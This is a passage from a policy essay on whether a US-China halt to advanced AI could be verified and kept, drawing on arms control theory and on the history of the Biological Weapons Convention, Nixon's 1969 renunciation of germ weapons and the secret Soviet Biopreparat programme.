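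A halt could offer China parity if it set a ceiling that both countries were allowed to reach. China could then catch up while the United States waited at the ceiling, a sacrifice that MIRI's draft calls for and that McGuire says no leader has ever made. Threatening to restrict China's chip supply might help persuade Beijing to accept the ceiling, since McGuire reports that Chinese officials and companies call American export controls the biggest constraint on their AI. But the threat would weaken as China learned to make its own chips. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that put the half-life of the West's hold on the supply chain at five to ten years, and they expect that hold to collapse sooner without stricter controls.

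## The case that only a ban that can be checked will hold

Some scholars of the same treaties care less about why rivals sign than about whether each can see what the other does afterwards. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union could watch each other's missiles and mostly kept to the limits on them, whereas nobody could watch Soviet laboratories, and the Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons. Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, argues that verified agreements and a good deal of luck kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse. If so, advocates of a halt need a way for Washington and Beijing to check each other more than they need a promise from either.

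Checks on compliance have always been hard to negotiate. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the two superpowers were close to banning all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors had to be able to visit the site, but each visit was also a chance to spy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley writes that each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to live with, and that neither came from a technical expert. The talks failed, and the treaty signed that August did not ban underground tests.

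### Why countries refuse inspectors

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman argue that countries often refuse arms inspections because inspectors would also see things that would help their own side win a war. Arms races are expensive, so both sides should prefer to agree on the same balance of power and save the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a country can remove its rival's fear by allowing inspections.

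In their model, one country could arm in secret. The other could tolerate this, respond with force or an arms build-up of its own, or offer concessions in return for restraint. A deal must reveal enough for the second country to catch cheating, but not so much that it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

The first requirement can be written as an inequality. Let λ be the chance that a cheat completes the weapon in a given period, and τ the chance that its rival catches an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the most the rival can offer for compliance, G is what the cheat gains by getting the weapon rather than being punished, and k is the cost of trying. Leaving out a discount for time, the promise holds if:

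(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If the cheat has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, the rival needs at least a one-in-three chance of catching it. If the cheat's chance doubles to 20 percent, the rival needs at least a seven-in-eight chance. Weapons that arrive quickly or greatly change the balance of power therefore need much closer watching. Coe and Vaynman note that it is also easier to hold a skilled nuclear state to a hundred warheads than to none, because a few hidden warheads matter less to a country that already faces a hundred.

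The model implies that a deal would always be possible, even over a decisive weapon that a country could build quickly, if inspectors could tell whether a country was complying without learning anything else. The rival would discover any cheating at once and could respond at least as well as it could have without a deal. This is encouraging for a halt, but it assumes that both countries would gain from restraint, and Daley stresses that verification can't create that shared interest. A government that expects a lead in AI to become permanent may not want to stop even if it could watch its rival perfectly, so the theory doesn't answer McGuire's objection.

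Iraq shows how dangerous it can be to refuse inspection. Saddam Hussein had suspended his banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet his officials went on obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the weapons also guarded Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Senior American officials took his resistance as proof that he was hiding something, and the United States invaded in 2003.

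Britain made a similar calculation between the world wars. It accepted limits on battleships without inspections because spies could easily see battleships being built. It resisted inspections of its other forces, partly because inspectors would have seen how low its military stocks had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

### One missile and one fermenter

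The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, a nuclear missile on a mobile launcher. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos but could easily lose track of one that moved at night. Coe and Vaynman reason that a ban therefore needed inspectors. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in American factories on those terms either.

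In the second round the Americans asked for access to just one production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the banned SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, so inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads. Both sides knew this system would miss some violations, but they accepted it because it would catch enough of them and expose far less. The Soviet leadership had also concluded that its generals resisted inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence, which suggests that the risk of inspection is partly a matter of political judgment.

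Satellite images of a vaccine plant show only the roof above its fermenter. Even an inspector standing beside the fermenter would need samples, production records and interviews with staff to learn what it was for, preferably before anyone could clean the tank. That much access could expose a company's strains and methods or, at a military laboratory, which diseases the country's soldiers have no protection against. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts no deal in this case, because remote monitoring is insufficient and any adequate inspection would reveal too much.

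The BWC exists anyway. One explanation is that the United States didn't want germ weapons even without a deal, a case that Coe and Vaynman set aside as uninteresting. It had already renounced the weapons, so it had little to lose by promising not to make them. The Soviet Union could sign while intending to break the promise because nobody was likely to catch it. The theory is therefore better at predicting whether a promise not to make germ weapons will hold than whether governments will make one.

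Vaynman returned to the problem with Tristan Volpe in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They ask how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. The first determines how closely inspectors have to look, and the second determines how much else they will learn. They apply these questions to 24 technologies and classify some of them differently in different periods.

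| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970. Best prospects for a deal. | Warships, combat aircraft. Deals rely on spying or on tightly restricted inspections. |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear material. Deals need intrusive inspections, which states can accept. | Cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology since 1953. Deals almost always fail. |

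The SS-20 is in the same category as warships. It was hard to mistake for anything civilian, but missiles of its range had many military roles, so inspecting them might reveal information about other weapons. The INF Treaty dealt with this by ending inspections after thirteen years and leaving verification after that to national technical means.

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited long-range missiles in 1972, and the two theories explain this success differently. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the rockets had changed too. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space flight and weapons. By the early 1970s its missiles sat in underground silos, while its space rockets still stood on open pads. Better satellites and the separation of missiles from space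 rockets probably both helped.

The fermenter falls in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", because its purpose is hard to determine and biotechnology is now used in so many industries that inspectors would learn a great deal unrelated to weapons. The BWC is the only agreement they find there, and they count it as support for their theory because it has no working verification. That is a little generous, since the theory gave governments almost no chance of reaching any agreement there. The Soviet biological weapons programme does support the part of the theory about detecting cheats.

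Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone too. In a footnote, Coe and Vaynman mention one possible way out, which is to ban civilian uses as well so that inspectors no longer have to tell them apart from military ones. Between the world wars, limiting tanks this way would have meant banning all motor vehicles, at an enormous cost to the economy. A halt would also cover both military and civilian AI, but only above its ceiling.

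### What five agreements suggest for AI

In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Wasil, Barnett and colleagues compare the BWC with four other arrangements: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites; the START treaties; the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban; and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary system for coordinating export controls. They conclude that any international agreement on AI will probably need to rest on effective verification. They suggest routine and short-notice inspections, continuous monitoring, and hardware that alerts an international authority to forbidden computation. They expect governments to accept more intrusion as they come to see the danger as greater.

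Their other lessons are about keeping such an agreement going. Leading AI powers may need guaranteed influence, as countries with advanced nuclear industries have on the IAEA's board. Other countries may need a share of the benefits, and the inspectorate will need technical staff who can keep up with the field.

The cases support the lesson about verification less clearly than Wasil and colleagues imply. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Defectors exposed the Soviet germ weapons programme, and the defection of Saddam's son-in-law led to the discovery of much that Iraq had hidden. After the 2002 disclosure, IAEA inspectors could go to Iran and establish that it had broken its obligations, while the BWC gave nobody a right to inspect Soviet laboratories. Inspections may matter as much for following up a tip as for finding the first sign of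 cheating.

Inspectors might not have made the BWC work as well as START. The two agreements differed in what they covered as well as in how members checked them, and fermenters are harder to check than missiles, even with inspectors. Wasil and colleagues give two reasons why the United States rejected a verification protocol for the BWC in 2001. In one passage, they say it feared exposing proprietary information, and in another, that it thought a cheat could still hide work at undeclared sites. They don't reconcile the two reasons, but Coe and Vaynman's theory can, because an inspection may expose too much unrelated information and still reveal too little about cheating.

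Verification also depends on governments continuing to allow it. Russia halted inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February. Both countries said they would still respect the treaty's limits, but neither could check the other's compliance as well as before. Even a government that detects cheating may do nothing about it. An occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. Inspectors documented the use of chemical weapons in Syria, but Russia's vetoes at the UN Security Council blocked much of the response.

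### Starting with smaller steps

Some analysts conclude that the United States and China should begin with measures that don't require inspectors. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as hotlines and advance notice of missile tests, that help rivals understand each other's actions without limiting their weapons. Lonergan (2026) places September's AI dialogue and incident channel in this category in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* Since they restrain neither country's AI, she thinks it makes more sense to judge them by whether they reduce tension and the risk of accidental escalation.

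AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from American and Chinese specialists that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave one government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. That risk is serious enough to justify some effort. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) supports measures to prevent accidents without unrealistic limits on military technology. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) expresses doubt that the old treaty system can be rebuilt with three leading nuclear powers, and describes cooperation on AI outside formal arms control as more promising.

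Vaynman and Volpe likewise suggest regulating what states do with a technology when they can't verify limits on having it. They acknowledge that other countries can then respond only after a violation has done its damage. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but if superintelligence would escape control, as advocates of a halt fear, there might be no chance to respond.

Daley considers a step between a hotline and a halt, in which the United States and China would declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computation and let a joint body monitor it. Neither would have to stop, but each would have warning of what the other was doing. He thinks this is most plausible while neither side can be sure of keeping a temporary lead. Even then, better monitoring could expose more secrets, and AI tools that help inspectors spot cheating would also help them extract information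 they weren't supposed to have.

Scholars disagree somewhat about whether confidence has to come first. The Chinese scholar Xiao Qian argues in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that confidence-building on AI requires the two countries to move beyond the security dilemma, in which each one's efforts to protect itself alarm the other. Coe and Vaynman see monitoring as the way out of that dilemma, since a country that would detect cheating immediately does not need to trust its rival. If they are right, years of building trust may be less useful than developing inspections that reveal very little beyond compliance.

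Advocates of a halt accept small steps, and MIRI's own plan begins with them, but they object to relying on them because superintelligence could arrive first. People who favour talks see the same problem. In *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing*, Lyons (2026) wanted cabinet-level talks on military AI by the end of the year but conceded that diplomacy moves only at "the speed of trust". Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control and recommend confidence-building for now, but they warn that AI may have advanced by the time negotiators finish.

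The Cold War timetable supports the objection. Nine years passed between the 1963 hotline and the first limits on offensive missiles, and another fifteen before the INF Treaty brought American inspectors to a Soviet missile plant. Some of that delay came from developing better satellites and less intrusive inspections, and AI may need a similar period of technical work. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements, while nobody yet has an equally reliable way to detect a dangerous AI system before it does harm. Researchers could work on such a method while the two governments talk, but both countries could keep developing AI in the meantime.

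## How much was given up when germ weapons were banned

Declassified American papers can be used to check the sceptics' claim that the United States gave up germ weapons because it had little use for them. Officials wrote most of these papers before the BWC existed, so they couldn't adjust their reasons to fit its outcome. Nixon's and Kissinger's memoirs don't help, because neither mentions the decision, as Wampler (2001) observes in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*.

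### The review of 1969

The American programme began in 1942, and by the late 1960s the army had a varied stockpile of germ weapons ready for use. In April 1969 Nixon's secretary of defence, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons by the National Security Council, where the president and his senior advisers settle security policy. Laird expected public criticism to grow. American forces were using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, and an outdoor test of nerve gas in Utah had gone wrong the year before and killed 3,000 sheep. In *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), Jonathan Tucker, an expert on chemical and biological weapons, stresses that television reports in early 1969 helped build public pressure.

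That October, staff of the National Security Council summarised the findings in ten pages. They concluded that lethal germ weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Their effects were hard to predict or confine, and in an all-out nuclear war they would probably be redundant. Retaliation with germs would also come too late to matter, since it would take time to notice an attack, strike back and wait for people to fall ill. The staff thought germs that only made people sick might help, but only against a poorly prepared enemy with no way to escalate.

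They wrote that a secret germ attack could kill large parts of the American population, and that the government could do little about it beyond public health measures and perhaps better warning devices. But an American germ arsenal wouldn't solve that problem, because the United States might not know whom to retaliate against.

The staff set out four options, ranging from a full arsenal to research for defence only. A full arsenal would have meant expanding the existing programme, which they called politically unacceptable. Every agency opposed a full arsenal except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff (JCS), the heads of the armed services. Laird's office recommended defensive research only. The typed text recorded that all the other agencies agreed, but someone then added "except JCS" by hand.

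Scientists close to the White House also favored giving up germ weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, sent his former colleague Kissinger studies arguing that the weapons carried high risks and had limited uses. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, endorsed a panel's advice to renounce them and destroy the stocks. He also wanted the decision heavily publicized, to overcome what he called a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity" about American policy.

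Kissinger took the staff's work to officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies on 30 October. The minutes, the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), show that the officials sent the main paper back for reworking and asked for, among other things, a clearer line between offensive and defensive research. Nixon and his senior advisers met on 18 November. The Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a State Department guide to the documents, describes that meeting as mainly about chemical weapons, so there was apparently little left to argue about on germ weapons by then.

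In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, delivered on 25 November, Nixon (1969) announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons, including those meant only to incapacitate, and would confine its research to defence. He ordered plans for disposing of the stocks and backed a British draft treaty that only Canada had supported until then. He gave up much less on chemical weapons, promising only that the United States would not use them first.

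*National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the National Security Council's formal order of the same day, told officials to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" and to treat the two programmes separately. It also allowed research on offensive uses where defence required it, so the United States was giving up its arsenal but not all the knowledge needed to build another.

Nixon hadn't mentioned toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. Because toxins aren't alive, officials could classify them as chemical weapons and keep them, and within weeks the press was reporting a disagreement about this. Nixon extended the renunciation to toxins in February 1970. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview with Meselson, credits him with changing Nixon's mind. He may well deserve the credit, but the toxin programme was small, and the Joint Chiefs thought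 only one of the toxins was worth further research.

In 1975 a Senate committee found that the CIA had violated Nixon's order by keeping a secret stock of germs and toxins. The stock was small, but Wampler describes it as enough to sicken or kill millions of people. Even in the country that gave these weapons up voluntarily, a presidential order didn't guarantee that every agency had complied.

### What the weapons could do and what they were worth

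Nixon told the public that biological warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and could cause global epidemics. Tucker (2000) calls these reasons "demonstrably false" in *Biological warfare*, a review of Ed Regis's history of the American programme. American and British scientists had run large trials on land and at sea with thousands of animals. Tucker writes that these trials showed the weapons were fairly predictable in a wide range of conditions, and that 1964 tests in the Pacific showed that attacks on the populations of whole cities were feasible. He also dismisses the danger of a global epidemic, because the diseases in the American arsenal did not spread from person to person. In his account, Nixon ended the programme just as it had succeeded after 25 years.

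If Tucker is right, the trials seriously weaken the argument that germ weapons were unreliable. Trials on animals in conditions chosen by the experimenters can't prove how an attack would go in a war, but they are better evidence than the general statements in the staff summary. The trials don't affect the argument that nuclear weapons made germ weapons unnecessary. The United States could already destroy any Soviet city with missiles in well under an hour, so a slower way of killing the same people added very little.

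Koblentz (2003), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, helps explain why a very lethal weapon can be of little use to a superpower. He cites an official American estimate that a germ attack could cause about as many casualties as a thermonuclear weapon. Germ weapons have serious drawbacks, including delayed effects and the risk of infecting friendly forces, but he thinks careful planning could overcome most of these. The weapons are still poor deterrents. A threat works only if the enemy knows about it, but a government has to hide its germ weapons because an attack relies on surprise, and an enemy that learned enough to be deterred could also prepare its hospitals.

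Regis gave a related explanation for why armies have not used germ weapons on a large scale. He thought them "exceedingly poor weapons" because they are silent, invisible and slow, and so can't shock an enemy into surrender. Tucker found it equally plausible that an invisible weapon would be more terrifying, and gave more weight to the long-standing moral revulsion against poison and disease.

Germ weapons would have been worth more to countries without nuclear weapons. The council's staff noted that the weapons were relatively inexpensive and that almost any industrial country could make them. Koblentz cites a 1969 United Nations study that ranked them as by far the cheapest way to cause civilian casualties, though he adds that nobody knows how it arrived at its figures. Tucker considers it plausible that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb" that would help poorer, hostile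 countries offset the American nuclear arsenal. On this view, Nixon was trying to persuade those countries that germ weapons weren't worth having, even though secret American trials had shown otherwise.

Nixon had political reasons as well. Tucker thinks he may have wanted to deflect criticism of the American use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam while remaining free to modernise the chemical arsenal, which mattered more to the Pentagon than germ weapons did. The day after the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger present the decision to the White House staff as an achievement that his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, couldn't have managed.

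These motives make the staff summary harder to interpret. Officials who wanted a popular announcement had reason to play down what the weapons could do, and the summary mentions political drawbacks under every option that involved keeping an offensive programme. But the same officials' treatment of chemical weapons suggests that they really did value germ weapons less. Much of the public anger was about gas and herbicides, so if public disgust had been the main reason for the decision, Nixon should have given up chemical weapons first. Instead he gave up germ weapons. Laird's office had recommended keeping the ability to retaliate in kind with chemical weapons, partly because that would force Soviet troops to fight in masks and protective clothing too.

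### From the British draft to the treaty

Britain had proposed banning germ weapons first and continuing to negotiate on chemical weapons, which were more complicated. The Soviet Union, its allies and many non-aligned countries wanted to ban both in one treaty. The American delegate in Geneva, James Leonard, told the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament that the two kinds of weapon were different enough to be treated separately. He was disappointed that other important countries had not followed the American decision.

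The British approach of dealing with germ weapons separately from chemical weapons suited Washington well. A single treaty would have required the Pentagon to give up chemical weapons, which it wanted to keep, as well as the germ weapons it had already lost. Negotiators were able to ban all germ weapons quickly because they postponed the argument over chemical weapons.

The Soviet Union reversed its position on 30 March 1971 by submitting its own draft of a separate ban on germ weapons. Guhin, a member of the National Security Council staff, told Kissinger the same day in *Shift in Soviet CBW Arms Control Position at Geneva*. He thought Moscow was apparently counting on the United States to ratify the Geneva Protocol before long, since the Soviet ambassador had earlier hinted at such an exchange. The Senate did not consent to ratification until December 1974, more than three years later.

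Agreement came quickly after that. On 5 August the United States submitted a draft, and the Soviet Union and six allies submitted another that was identical except for the title, according to the Office of the Historian's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971). In New Zealand, the Press' *Germ warfare pact nearer* (1971) reported that the Soviet Union had suddenly abandoned two years of criticism of the British draft. In November, the British minister Joseph Godber told Parliament that the new text covered much the same ground as Britain's, although it came directly from the Soviet version (Hansard, 1971).

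The British draft had been stronger in some respects. It banned the use of germ weapons as well as their possession. American officials thought they could do without that article, since a country with no germ weapons has none to use. The British draft also provided for the UN secretary-general to investigate automatically if a country complained of a germ attack against it. A member of Parliament asked Godber whether the government would try to restore this provision, but the final treaty left it out. Governments began signing the treaty on 10 April 1972 in London, Moscow and Washington.

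### What the members promised

The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) is short. Four of its articles matter most here.

In Article I, members promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to use germs or toxins for hostile purposes. The ban therefore depends on purpose, so the same germ can be legal in one laboratory and forbidden in another. Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, credits this breadth with helping the ban survive decades of scientific change. He adds that it now turns disputes over compliance into arguments about interpretation, which the treaty provides no inspectors to settle.

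Under Article V, members agree to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problems that come up. If a member believes another has broken the treaty, Article VI allows it to complain to the UN Security Council, with whatever evidence it has. Members also promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. But the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, the treaty's three depositaries, could each veto a Council investigation, so the Soviet Union could have blocked any investigation of itself.

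Article XIII makes the treaty permanent but lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The member must tell the other members and the Security Council what those events are. The State Department, the Pentagon and the government's arms control agency had instructed the American negotiators to propose a standard withdrawal clause, so the United States kept a legal way to return to weapons it had already decided to destroy. The notice requirement gives other countries some warning, but only if a government that changes its mind is willing to announce it.

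### Why Washington accepted a ban without inspectors

Kissinger explained the American position to Nixon in the spring of 1971 in *Negotiation of a Convention Banning Biological Weapons*. He wrote that on-site inspection couldn't be effective without being "extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR", and that germ weapons were of questionable utility. All the agencies therefore considered a complaints procedure the only system they could get, and "hence adequate for these particular weapons".

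The only available system would be inadequate if Soviet cheating would do the United States much harm, but American officials had reason to think it wouldn't. They had decided that germ weapons were not much use, and they still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Kissinger also pointed out that the treaty would bind other countries to a policy the United States had "already adopted unilaterally". The United States would gain if every other member obeyed, and even if the Soviet Union cheated, it would have given up only weapons it had planned to do without before the treaty.

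American officials were more careful about chemical weapons. In 1972 they considered several possible treaties, and Laird favoured one that would ban the production and transfer of lethal chemicals but leave existing stocks alone. Edward David, by then Nixon's science adviser, wanted no limits on production or stocks, so that the United States could still retaliate. Kissinger wrote "How could we monitor?" next to Laird's preferred option in a staff paper, according to the Office of the Historian. A year earlier he had accepted a treaty on germ weapons without a good way to monitor it.

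### What follows for a capability that both sides want

The American decision refutes the broadest objection to a halt, that a great power never gives up a weapon that works. The United States had an arsenal that could have killed enormous numbers of people, and it destroyed that arsenal without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. What officials wrote before the decision is better evidence of the weapons' value than the decision itself, since it is circular to argue that the weapons must have been worthless because Nixon gave them up. Those officials described the weapons as dangerous but said they added little to the forces the United States already had.

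That evidence mostly supports the sceptics. The Joint Chiefs thought the United States lost something in 1969, but it didn't give up an advantage it expected to need. It also didn't give up its germ weapons in exchange for the Soviets giving up theirs. By the time the two governments negotiated, the United States had already ordered an end to its offensive programme, and it was the only one of the two prepared to defend losing such a programme. A halt to superintelligence would need each country to give up something it wants because the other is doing so too, and the BWC negotiations never tested that kind of bargain.

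Advocates of a halt could draw a different lesson from Nixon's announcement, since his warning about unpredictable and uncontrollable consequences is close to their own case against superintelligence. If an American review found that superintelligence would probably escape its builders, the United States would have a reason to stop whatever China did, just as it stopped making germ weapons without a Soviet promise. But the danger Nixon warned of may not have influenced his decision much. Tucker thinks the warning was untrue of the American arsenal, and Nixon had nuclear weapons to fall back on. He also had the results of many years of trials, while nobody can test a superintelligence before building it.

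Banning cheap germ weapons helped the United States preserve its nuclear advantage over poorer countries. A ceiling on AI, by contrast, would hold back the leader most, at least while the most advanced systems depend on huge numbers of expensive chips. If superintelligence became cheap enough for many countries to build, American officials might see a ban differently, since it would then protect their country's lead, but it would also be much harder to police.

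Chemical weapons are a closer comparison with AI, because both superpowers had large arsenals and wanted to keep them. The negotiators who finished the germ weapons ban in 1971 also promised to keep working towards a ban on chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention didn't open for signature until 1993, after the Cold War had ended, and it required members to let inspectors in.

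## The Soviet germ weapons programme under the ban

The Soviet leadership approved a large expansion of its germ weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). That date comes from *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014), a statement to the US Congress. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) places the decision between 1969 and 1971.

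Most later accounts rely on *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a 900-page history also written mainly by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. Russia keeps its archives on the programme closed and has made it a crime to disclose anything about it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the two men therefore spent about a decade interviewing roughly a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists and dozens of other people. Most of the scientists had worked on the nominally civilian side and lacked the clearance to hear how the leadership reached its decisions, so they knew far more about the laboratory work than about why the government wanted it.

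The programme began in 1928. Zilinskas writes that by the late 1960s most of the defence ministry's highest officials, like Nixon's advisers, had come to believe that nuclear weapons far superseded germ weapons. But the Soviet Union rebuilt its programme around genetic engineering, which Western biologists were just beginning to develop.

The programme became illegal in March 1975, when the treaty took effect. When the Soviet Union ratified the treaty that year, it declared that it had no biological weapons.

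### A civilian front

The Soviet government hid the expansion behind an organisation called Biopreparat. A secret decree ordered its creation in 1971, and it was formally set up in April 1974. Biopreparat officially belonged to the civilian microbiology industry, which made medicines and food supplements, but it reported to the 15th Directorate of the Soviet General Staff, which ran the germ weapons programme. The ministries of defence, health and agriculture also had their own weapons facilities.

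Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites across the four organisations, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. Other accounts attribute about 40 sites to Biopreparat alone by 1988. The totals depend partly on whether one includes factories that made ordinary products in peacetime and would have switched to weapons on command. Leitenberg thinks at least seven or eight such plants stood ready and together could have started producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order.

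Estimates of the staff are rougher still. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) put the whole programme at "tens of thousands" of people at its peak, and some estimates for Biopreparat alone run from 30,000 to 40,000. Far fewer people knew what they were working on. One virus institute in Siberia employed 4,200 people, but only 30 of them had clearance for offensive work, according to slides from Leitenberg's lecture on the book (CISSM, University of Maryland, 2019).

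The institutes managed this with layers of cover stories, which the CISSM slides call legends. They told local people and most of their staff that they did civilian research, and about 15 percent of the work was civilian, to keep the story believable. They told employees with more access that they were developing defences against germ attack. Only the small group with the highest clearance learned that the work was offensive. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, later scoffed that only a child could have failed to guess its real purpose.

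The KGB, the Soviet security service, kept two departments in each institute to guard documents and control communications. *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported in 1975 that the BWC had entered into force, but did not print the articles that ban the weapons and require their destruction. Scientists at the military institutes knew about the treaty, and their superiors told them the Americans were breaking it. Biopreparat's scientists say nobody told them about the treaty.

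The programme was hidden from senior officials too. Politburo papers referred to germ weapons only as "special problems". The slides list just four people who knew everything in 1990: General Secretary Mikhail Gorbachev, the defence minister, the head of the KGB and the party secretary for the defence industry. Leitenberg writes, however, that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo.

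The Foreign Ministry's diplomats had to deny the programme. In 1990 Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, brought the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, a draft reply to an American and British protest. According to Alibekov, Karpov said that he knew what Alibekov did and that "none of what is written here is true".

### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 an anthrax epidemic killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock. People can catch it by touching an infected animal, eating its meat or, more rarely, inhaling the bacterium's spores. The city had a military microbiology laboratory known as Compound 19.

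In October 1979 a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt briefly reported a germ accident, and early in 1980 it described an explosion at a military site near Sverdlovsk. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how American intelligence agencies reacted. At first the CIA thought the evidence insufficient to blame a weapons laboratory. Analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from spring 1979. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and learned that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city. An undated CIA memorandum, probably from 1980, called the case for an accident with a weapons agent circumstantial but compelling. National technical means had recorded the signs at the time, but nobody understood them until analysts learned from émigrés' rumours where to look.

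Moscow blamed the outbreak on tainted meat. In March 1980 the official news agency, TASS, published an article called "A Germ of Lying", in which it described a natural outbreak among farm animals and accused Washington of trying to spur the arms race. The story's carefully constructed details appeared in Soviet medical, veterinary and legal journals later that year. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, according to the CISSM slides, and Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans were harming the BWC.

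Some American scientists found the Soviet story believable. The most prominent was Meselson, the biologist who had advised Kissinger against germ weapons. The CIA asked him to review its evidence, and he seriously doubted it. The agencies thought that some victims had inhaled spores and that others had later eaten contaminated meat, but the doctors' second-hand accounts mentioned no intestinal anthrax. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk that April had noticed nothing unusual. The same agencies were accusing Soviet allies of spraying a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, an accusation Meselson helped discredit.

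The epidemic misled almost everyone because deaths continued for nearly two months. Experts at the time believed that inhaled anthrax made people ill within days, so a single cloud of spores did not seem to explain the later cases. Researchers later rediscovered studies from the 1950s showing that the disease could take weeks to appear.

In April 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet doctors to present their account in the United States. They reported 96 human cases and 64 deaths, and attributed all the deaths to eating infected meat. According to Wampler and Blanton, Meselson called this explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax, and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it. He later gave a more guarded account, in which the doctors had made a plausible case that needed more evidence. He had been asking to visit the city since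 before 1986, but the Soviet government had not let him.

His mistake is easier to understand because the BWC allows vaccine research. Other scientists pointed out that even if spores had escaped from Compound 19, the laboratory might have been working on a vaccine. The United States had to show both that there had been a leak and that the laboratory's work was forbidden, and it had no right to enter the building. In the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*, Meselson said of the Soviet version that one can make "a completely crazy story" plausible by the way one designs it.

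### Two defectors and a president

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain. (Zilinskas gives March, but the date in most accounts is October.) British and American officials questioned him for months. He described a programme far larger than either government had suspected, and he was their first witness who had helped to run it.

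President George H. W. Bush, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and their senior officials privately pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister to close the programme. They did so on as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991, according to Leitenberg. Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. Hoffman (2010), who published some of those papers, describes leaders debating how to maintain the cover-up while the protests continued.

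Gorbachev forced deep cuts in missiles and tanks on his generals but did not end the germ programme. Leitenberg's explanation is fairly sympathetic to him. By late 1990 Gorbachev faced food shortages, independence movements and a challenge from Boris Yeltsin, and he had turned for support to the hardliners who controlled the programme. The American and British governments did not want to weaken him further.

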